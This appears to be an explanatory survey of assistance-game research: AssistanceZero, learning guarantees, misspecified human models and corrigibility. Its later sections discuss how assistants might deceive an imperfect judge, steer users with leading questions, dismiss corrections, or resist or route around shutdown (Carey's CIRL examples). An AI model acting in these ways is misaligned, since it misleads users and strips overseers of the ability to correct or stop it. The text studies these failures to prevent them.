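The two models trained purely by reinforcement learning build much faster than people and predict people's actions badly. One of them uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, and it approximates the noisily rational human that most of this field assumes. Pure imitation predicts people's actions best, but its small errors add up until its building falls behind theirs. The piKL model searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what the imitation model would do. It predicts people's actions almost as well as pure imitation and builds at nearly human speed.

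The choice of human model affected how useful the assistants were. The researchers trained one assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the two reinforcement learning models performed worst, and those trained with piKL models generally performed best.

### Predicting the goal and searching for an action

The researchers first tried to train the assistant with PPO, which largely failed. An assistant that doesn't know the goal makes many mistakes early in training, so the clearest pattern in the rewards was that building loses points, and the assistant learned to build little or nothing. The rewards are also noisy because they depend on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and PPO has to use them to learn both what the human wants and how to act on it.

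The AssistanceZero algorithm separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules of the game. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human will do and the reward depends on a hidden goal, so the network has to predict both. From the history of play, it estimates:

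- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward is still to come
- which block belongs at each location in the goal house
- what the human will do next

There are too many possible houses (10⁴⁰⁰) to store a probability for each, so the network predicts ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in total. These numbers don't represent how the blocks depend on each other, for example that both ends of a wall are probably the same height. The network makes up for this by predicting the whole house again after every action, so a single new block can change its predictions for the entire wall.

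To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each simulation, it repeats these steps:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that the network recommends, that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over its predictions of the goal.

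When a simulation reaches a situation that the search hasn't visited before, the network estimates the reward still to come, and the assistant uses the total reward to update the estimated values of the actions that led there. The averaging in step 3 makes the assistant cautious. For example, if it is 80% sure that a block belongs at a location that should otherwise stay empty, placing the block is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it were only 50% sure, placing the block would be worth nothing on average.

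During training, the program knows the goal of each simulated game, so it can correct the network's predictions of the house. It also trains the network to recommend the actions that the search ends up choosing. The researchers then tested the assistants on 1,000 games with new houses and the imitation model as the human:

| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
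|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 21% fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so in this game the search helps by improving the network during training.

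The best PPO version got extra guidance on where to place blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions, so it no longer had the shared reward of an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, because it may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

They also built two assistants modelled on today's language tools. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code autocomplete tool learns from existing programs. The other started from this predictor and learned to imitate the experienced human helper. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that normally comes before RLHF. With the piKL model as the human, the two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, compared with 26.0% for AssistanceZero. But the SFT assistant had only nine recorded sessions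 of human help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps of simulated play, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

### Sixteen players and no questions in words

Sixteen people then tried the assistants in Minecraft. Each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the SFT assistant and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper they had.

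Players needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The study is small, but the houses were new to the assistant, and its model of the human came from recordings of five people, so the benefit didn't depend on data about the particular player.

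The assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it never asks anything in words. It learns the goal from what the player builds and corrects. Players were impressed by how it used corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others.

Placing a block the assistant is unsure about can therefore serve the same purpose as asking a question, since the player's reaction shows whether the block was right. The experiments don't show whether the assistant ever places one for that reason. The scoring also penalizes wrong guesses only lightly. The pair loses a point for a wrong block and regains it when the player removes the block, so the only loss is from the delay. A real player who has to keep removing wrong blocks may be bothered by them more than the scoring reflects.

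### What a learning pair can be sure of

AssistanceZero has no proof of how close it gets to the best possible policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game that the human and the assistant repeat for T rounds. In each round, the human sees a new preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action before it responds, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant sees the rewards. For example, a user might press one of a few unlabelled buttons each morning, and the assistant has to learn what to bring for each.

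The researchers measure success by assistance regret. They take the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen with hindsight, and compare the players with a fraction α of it:

assistance regret = α × (best total in hindsight) − (total actually earned)

For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, their algorithms keep the regret to roughly T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for the human to announce a change of convention, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall takes 4 times as many rounds. In the long run, a pair that could have earned 0.9 per round is guaranteed about 0.57.

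The 63% figure also appeared in the guarantee for choosing questions greedily, and diminishing returns are the reason in both cases. The more wishes the robot's existing responses satisfy, the less a new response adds.

No fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose the user has three buttons and the robot can prepare 100 trays, each satisfying some of the user's possible wishes. To do as well as possible, the players have to find the three trays that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

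The guarantee also requires the human to calculate a good policy for both players, follow their own half, and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant's task is more practical, since the assistant only has to learn which response to each human action earns the most reward. Real users won't calculate a policy for both players, so the theorem doesn't establish how well such an assistant would learn from them.

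The proof allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. If an opponent can choose each preference after seeing all the earlier rounds, the regret can grow in proportion to T. In one example, there are three wishes and two buttons, and the players score 1 point whenever the robot guesses the wish correctly. Both players can randomize, but neither knows the other's random choice in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that in every round there is some wish the players will get right with probability at most 1/2, and the opponent picks that one. In hindsight, the players could have ignored the rarest wish, used the buttons for the other two and been right in at least 2/3 of the rounds. They therefore lose at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round on average, however long they play. With five wishes and four buttons, the 63% guarantee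 fails too, because the opponent can still limit the players to 1/2 a point per round, which is slightly less than 63% of the 4/5 they could have scored in hindsight.

People's wishes change in response to what a robot does, since someone who has just had tea is less likely to want another cup. But users aren't trying to make the robot fail. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reaction, though a robot may still learn well from ordinary ones.

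### Training language models without human ratings

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, as a replacement for RLHF. The messages would be the actions and the conversation so far would be the state. θ would be a written description of a task, hidden from the assistant. Two other language models would see the description. One would play the user, and the other would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

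Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and it would also gain less by deceiving the user. Under RLHF, an assistant that convinces a rater that faulty code works gets a good rating. In the proposed game, convincing the simulated user earns nothing if the hidden tests fail, so the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss.

These advantages depend on an accurate judge. In the building game, a program can compare every block with the goal, so the reward is exact. A language model that judges conversations will make mistakes, and training will favour any answer that exploits them. The assistant then has an incentive to deceive the judge instead of the user. Software tests are harder to exploit, although a program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. The simulated user also has to be realistic. Realism already mattered in the building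 game, where people can do little except move and handle blocks, and conversation is much harder to imitate.

The building experiments don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the researchers didn't train an RLHF assistant. Raters would have had to judge single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are just movement.

The algorithm doesn't transfer directly either, because AssistanceZero predicts a block for each location, and a task described in words has no list of locations. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) say that existing solvers can't handle goals and conversations in natural language. They define a conversational assistance game and solve it approximately while the assistant is running, with no training. A language model proposes a handful of intentions the user might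 have and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve its final action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's effort.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less when simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, and it needed fewer clarifications in total. They haven't yet tested the method with real users, and it looks only one question ahead.

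Other researchers train assistants on simulated conversations, usually with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) cites two systems from 2025, SWEET-RL and UserRL, as examples. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the user model has access to the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, and the assistant learns when to ask for clarification and when to give an answer that covers several meanings. As in CIRL, the user has information that the assistant lacks, but here the user model follows fixed rules.

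*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closest to the proposal. A language model reads real chatbot conversations and summarises what each user wanted. A simulator then plays a user with that goal for up to five turns, and a judge that knows the goal scores the assistant. The paper also discusses the gap between simulated and real users as a problem for this kind of training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trains an assistant in simulation, by withholding parts of the user's request, but evaluates it with people, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on the user.

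*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) departs from the proposal by taking the reward from the simulated user. Assistants trained this way met more of the requirements on each task's checklist than assistants trained with a separate judge, and took much less computation to train. But the argument that assistance games discourage deception relies on a judge whose scores the assistant can't raise by fooling the user. If the simulated user supplies the reward, the assistant may again get more reward by fooling it. The assistants also started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the result shows what simulated conversations can add to ordinary training, not whether they could replace it.

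## Checking for a wrong model of the person or of the goals

Every method so far assumes that the user's true θ is among the values the robot considers possible, and that the choice model describes how the user really answers. If either assumption is false, the robot still uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each answer, and it usually becomes more confident as answers come in. This problem is called misspecification. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines it as the case in which no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the true output, and warns that the resulting belief may be biased. Because the robot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its model is misspecified, designers need other ways to check.

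### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the direct route through the kitchen crosses a pale rug. The user is in a hurry, with weights of (3, 1) on speed and distance, but hates tea stains, so crossing the rug subtracts 5 from a route's value. When someone is in the chair, the direct route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to this user and the detour is worth 9. The robot has no feature for rugs. Its only candidates are the hurried and the cautious user from the earlier example, each with probability 1/2.

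The robot asks about five such pairs of routes, and the user picks the detour each time. The robot is now 99.8% sure that the user is cautious. Another question would gain less than 0.02 bits of information, so a robot that is penalized for each question stops asking. It then makes two mistakes. In a hall without a rug, it takes the detour when the user would prefer the direct route. When the kitchen is empty, both routes keep equally clear of people, so the robot takes the faster one, across the rug.

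*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect when the robot's hypotheses leave out the person's goal. Designers usually fix β, the person's reliability, in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the goal, θ. If the person's behaviour looks random under every θ the robot considers, the right θ is probably missing.

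In the rug example, a robot that asked only about the occupied chair would never find out that its model of the user was wrong. It could also ask about the same two routes in an empty kitchen, where this user would pick the detour 88% of the time, a cautious user 27%, and a hurried user 5%. Because the robot already has five answers that fit a cautious user very well, it would take six detours in a row in the empty kitchen before random answering explained the whole record better than caution.

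Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it gave every set of weights about the same low probability and estimated a very low β.

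Two further tests went less well. In one, which used a different starting position, some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered, so a high β doesn't prove that the list of features is complete. In the other test, the robot had the right feature, distance from the table. The best path by the designer's formula drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration was too little for a confident inference, although all 12 together gave the right answer. A low β may therefore only mean that people don't move as the formula assumes.

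### Ignoring a correction or asking about it

The same researchers applied the idea to people pushing the arm while it works. The robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient. Someone turning the cup upright may also lower the arm, but inefficiently, so the robot estimates a low β and hardly changes its weights.

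Twelve new participants corrected the arm in four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than fixing it (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but didn't rate it as significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. We should expect this, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle avoids learning something false but still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

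Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain, or stop and ask for clarification. Dismissing a correction is reasonable if it was an accidental bump. But a robot that dismisses every correction it can't explain will most reliably ignore people about the things its designer forgot to include. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger in systems that can modify themselves. Such a system might discard a concept like consent because it seems redundant for earning reward, and then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper derives this danger from a theoretical framework and illustrates it with empirical results, but doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

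Asking is the more useful response if the answer can add the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops updating its weights when its estimate of β falls below a threshold, and switches to learning a new feature. It asks for "feature traces", which *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The person doesn't have to give any numerical values. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of each trace and weakens along the way, so a trace of 20 states gives it 190 ordered pairs.

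In experiments on a physical arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The user study took place online with a simulated arm because of the pandemic, and the users' input was worse, though still informative. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, it usually generalised better than a neural network trained directly on demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear with features taught by novices. The method also depends on the robot noticing that a feature is missing. Merker and colleagues start with an easier problem, because their robot asks about features that are badly taught but already on its list.

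Describing goals in language lets an assistant consider goals that weren't listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) introduces open-universe assistance games, in which the assistant keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary sentences and changes the set of goals during the conversation. If the user mentions the rug, "keep tea off the rug" can become a goal even if no programmer thought of it. The set can still lack a goal that the user never hints at. In three text-based tasks, assistants that tracked goals explicitly followed users' preferences better than assistants that worked from the conversation alone.

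Choosing questions carefully doesn't make up for a poor set of candidate models. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In some simulations, the person followed a small decision tree while the learner assumed a weighted sum. When the mismatch was large, actively chosen questions did no better than random ones. An active learner picks questions that distinguish between its candidate models, which is little use if all of them are wrong.

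### Keeping options open instead

If designers can't list the person's possible goals, a robot might still help without inferring any. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) have the robot increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person can affect their surroundings. In a simple deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach within a given number of steps. Someone who can reach 8 places has 3 bits of empowerment. Opening a door to 8 more places raises this to 4 bits, but opening a second door to the same 8 places adds nothing.

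They compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trap a person and only the robot can move them. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
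| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inference is faster when the list of possible goals is short and correct. Listing every square guarantees that the true goal is included, yet it did no better than a short list that omitted the true goal. In the failed trials, the robot put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the robot no further evidence, and the trial ran to its limit of 1,000 steps. The robot could have ended the deadlock by asking a question, but the simulation didn't allow questions. Du and colleagues suggest switching to empowerment in such cases.

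In another test, people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an assistant that used a simplified measure of empowerment. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully more often. Stability helps wherever the person wants to land. Empowerment gives an assistant little reason to bring tea, however, because a full cup on the table hardly changes where the user can go. It also counts options that nobody wants. It is better suited to preventing harm, or to removing obstacles for a person who will do the rest, than to finishing a job for them.

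*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a related way to protect options. A robot does its assigned task but is penalised for changing its own ability to pursue a range of other goals. A factory robot trained this way has a reason not to break expensive equipment, because many goals require that equipment. The method produced cautious behaviour in small simulated worlds, even when the other goals were random.

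Turner also describes an assistance game in which the human reveals the goal only after a delay. Until then, the robot does best by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible goals, much as the baker in the earlier example makes a crust that suits any filling. The designer still has to supply that range, but a rough one may be enough to protect a rug it doesn't include, since many other goals are also easier to achieve in a kitchen without spills.

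### Answers with a consistent bias

Random mistakes cancel out over many answers, but if the mistakes are consistent, asking more questions can make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a hurried user, who prefers the direct route by 1, also favours whichever option they saw last, as strongly as if it were worth 2 more. The robot always shows the detour second, so the user picks it 73% of the time. After 10 answers, the robot's typical odds are about 7 to 1 that the user is cautious, and after 50 they are over 12,000 to 1.

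The robot can easily correct for this bias by varying the order at random. The user then picks the detour 39% of the time overall, and the robot correctly settles on "hurried". A designer who knows about a bias can often structure the questions to cancel it, but reordering can't correct for a user who always underestimates how long a detour takes.

Another option is to include the person's bias in the model. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a small reward nearby instead of a large one far away. A robot that assumes noisily rational choice infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In tests on random decision problems and simulated driving, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A robot with the correct model of the irrationality sometimes learned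 more from a biased person than from a rational one.

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions. There is always a possible human whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, and for whom those demonstrations are the most likely ones, but the robot's squared error in θ is more than half its largest possible value. The proof constructs this human by changing behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and real biases are unlikely to line up with the data like this.

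The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further mustn't make vanilla attractive again. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the true person and the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the bound, so work on better models of people pays off. In experiments with simulated biases, and with demonstrations from real people in a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

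The bound doesn't shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, which fits the example of the user who favours the last option. It also applies to θ, not to the robot's later behaviour. Hong and colleagues point out that a small error in θ can cause a large loss in some environments, so no such guarantee on behaviour is possible without knowing where the robot will work.

### Telling a bias from a wish

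It would be convenient if the robot could learn a person's biases and wishes together, from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns wishes into actions, including every bias. The robot sees only the actions. Here are three explanations of a user who always picks the detour:

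| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep clear of people | Picks the best option |
| To pass close to people | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Always picks the detour, out of habit |

All three predict the same answer. We can extend each of them to cover everything the user does, including their answers to questions about their habits. Every question the robot could ask then has zero information gain about which of the three is correct.

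Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when too many fit, does not work here. The habit explanation is among the simplest because it needs only a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account has to describe both the wishes and the biases. The explanation in which the user has exactly the opposite wishes and pursues them exactly backwards is about as simple as the true one.

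The result rules out learning without assumptions, but researchers do make them. For example, assuming that people choose in a noisily rational way excludes people who pick the worst option on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because no observation can establish them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many such assumptions. A designer can use these shared assumptions but has to choose which to build in, and cannot check that choice by collecting more answers.

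### People who are still finding out what they like

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ, but a user offered an unfamiliar tea doesn't yet know whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In this variant, the human suggests an option, the robot decides which one the human gets, and only the human sees the reward.

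If the human already knows the best option and only occasionally requests another by mistake, the robot can bring whatever they request most often. The expected total loss from its mistakes then stays finite, however long the game lasts. The same policy can fail with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose the usual tea pleases the user on half of all mornings, and a new one would please them on 80%. The first cup of the new tea has a 20% chance of disappointing them. If it does, a user who always requests the tea with the better record so far will never ask for it again, and a robot that follows the most frequent request will never bring it.

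A robot that allows for the human's learning can do better by bringing the neglected tea anyway, at longer and longer intervals. Chan and colleagues prove that this is enough to shrink the average loss per round to zero, provided the human most often requests whatever has the best record. When they trained robots in simulation, those that expected a learner explored on the human's behalf, watched what the human chose, and then acted on those choices, while those that expected an expert skipped the exploration.

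They also found that people who do better alone don't always do better with help. Suppose a user asks for the same tea again after a good cup and switches after a bad one. If one tea pleases them on 80% of mornings and another on 50%, they will be pleased on only 71% of mornings in the long run, because they keep abandoning the better tea. But the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last cup went, so it can keep count and bring the better tea, doing as well as if it had observed every outcome directly.

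A more sensible user keeps track of averages and doesn't change their request because of one bad cup. They do better alone, but their requests reveal less about each cup. The best helper for the first user can therefore do more than the best helper for this one. The proof assumes the robot knows which strategy the human follows. The result suggests that a robot could ask "How was it?", but it doesn't show that people should choose erratically.

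A person's wishes may also change while the robot is asking about them. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who partway through simplified their moral views, began to consider more factors, or changed their views completely. With few features, one of the two active methods recovered quickly and beat random questions. With many features and a drastic change, neither method beat random questions, and sometimes they did worse, because they had chosen each question based on answers that no longer applied.

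### Answers that the robot has shaped

A robot that learns and acts at the same time may be able to affect what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues analysed this problem in 2020. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the hurried user and the cautious user. It can ask either a neutral question or a leading one that everybody says yes to, such as "You'd like it quickly, wouldn't you?"

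| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward if the stated wish counts as the true one | 9 | 10 |
| Expected reward if θ was fixed before the question | 9 | 8.5 |

A robot that takes whatever the user says as the goal prefers the leading question, because a hurried user is easier to satisfy. It expects 10 but delivers 7.5 on average, since half of its users are actually cautious. A CIRL robot treats θ as a fact that its questions can't change. Everyone answers "yes" to the leading question, so the answer carries no information. The robot would then fall back on the detour and earn 8.5, so it prefers to ask neutrally.

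This protection works only if the robot's choice model accounts for the question being leading. If the model treats the "yes" as an honest report, the robot will infer that every user is hurried. The protection also fails if θ can change. Someone who has drunk the robot's choice of tea for a year may come to prefer it, but CIRL cannot represent this change because it draws θ once at the start.

The robot can also affect the user's answers by changing what they see. In CIRL both players see the whole state, but a user in the next room may see the cup arrive and miss the puddle behind the table. If they say they are pleased, a robot that assumes they saw everything will conclude that they don't mind spills. The robot should interpret the praise as a judgement of what the user believes happened.

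Emmons and colleagues (2024) studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the situation. They found that even a robot with the right objective can have a reason to interfere with what the human observes. Some interference is harmless, such as hiding clutter so that the human notices an important message. But the shared reward doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot will keep the human fully informed. The argument that made CIRL manageable also relies on the human being able to work out exactly what the robot believes, so it fails when the robot has seen things that the human hasn't.

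### Two people in one kitchen

Now suppose a hurried and a cautious person share the kitchen and answer equally often, and the robot assumes they are one person. It hears "detour" 61% of the time, yet after 20 answers the typical odds are about 350 to 1 in favour of "hurried". A hurried user picks the detour by mistake fairly often, but a cautious one almost never picks the direct route, so "hurried" explains the mixture better. The robot therefore takes the direct route, which is worth 10 + 5 = 15 to the pair, although the detour is worth 9 + 8 = 17.

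Recording who gave each answer solves the inference problem. The robot then has two beliefs and needs a rule for combining them, which it can't get from the answers. Adding up the rewards, as in the last paragraph, requires the two people's weights to be on the same scale. The scale of θ made no difference with a single user, but now doubling one person's weights doubles their influence.

Choices also can't determine the scale of θ because, as Bobu and colleagues note, doubling θ and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A robot that assumes β = 1 for everyone will therefore infer that a person who answers more consistently cares more, when that person may only be paying closer attention.

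Adding up rewards can also give users a reason to misrepresent their preferences. If the hurried person behaves as though their weights were (12, 4), the direct route's total becomes 45 and the detour's 44, so the robot takes the direct route they wanted. In CIRL, a person has an incentive to teach the robot honestly because the two share a reward. That incentive disappears when the robot serves a compromise between people who disagree.

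### When the robot no longer expects to learn

A CIRL robot defers to its user because it expects to learn from them. In the off-switch game, the gain from waiting for permission shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Once the robot has learned everything it expects to learn from the user, it has no reason to accept correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named this objection the problem of fully updated deference.

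This can happen even while the robot is still uncertain about what the user wants. If it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would object whether or not the papers matter, it learns nothing about their importance from an objection. It may then clear the papers despite the user's protests.

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents normally have incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats this definition. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a robot that learns its goal from a human can fail to cooperate in this way because of a small programming error.

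In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 10%, the robot has a sign error and believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ, because it calculates a value of 2 or 54, both more than 1. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

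Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give after the robot's first move, and tries several designs:

| Design | Best average the human can get |
|---|---|
| Robot decides for itself whether to obey the instruction | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where shutdown is possible | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
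| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and avoidance has a small penalty | Positive |
| As above, with compensation for shutting down, and avoidance has a small benefit | Negative |

In the first design, the faulty robot ignores the instruction because shutting down is worth 0 and the robot expects more from continuing. Hard-coding the shutdown response works until the robot finds a way around the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off, so it never does anything useful. Compensation gives the robot the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch is slightly worse for the robot, but fails if avoiding it is slightly better, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

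Defenders of assistance games accept that a robot stops deferring when it is certain about what the person wants, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved it. One reply is that the robot is often right not to defer, just as a car shouldn't obey a toddler. This reply holds if the robot's belief is correct. Carey points out that the theorems showing a benefit from disobedience assume a correct belief, and his example of a sign error violates that assumption.

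Another reply is to give the robot such a broad range of hypotheses that it never becomes certain of something false. In the rug example, even a small initial probability on "the user cares about something else here" would grow as the user kept objecting. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's pragmatic robot could change its mind quickly from an initial belief of 1%, but no amount of evidence raises a belief that starts at zero. Carey objects that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Real systems use approximations, and the guarantee holds only if these are free of bugs and cover everything that might ever matter.

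The robot could also test its model before relying on it. In a 2017 proposal by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys every instruction for a trial period and checks how well it would have predicted them. If its predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. This catches many faults, but Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good one repeatedly, scores its predictions as perfect, and then performs the bad one every time. Bobu and colleagues' confidence estimate would also miss this fault, because the robot's model predicts everything the human does.

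Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The robot should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could be described within the CIRL framework but doesn't construct one, and his compensation examples show how hard it is to get these incentives right. A designer could combine the module with a broad range of hypotheses, so that the robot usually defers because it expects to learn something, and the module can override it when that expectation is wrong.
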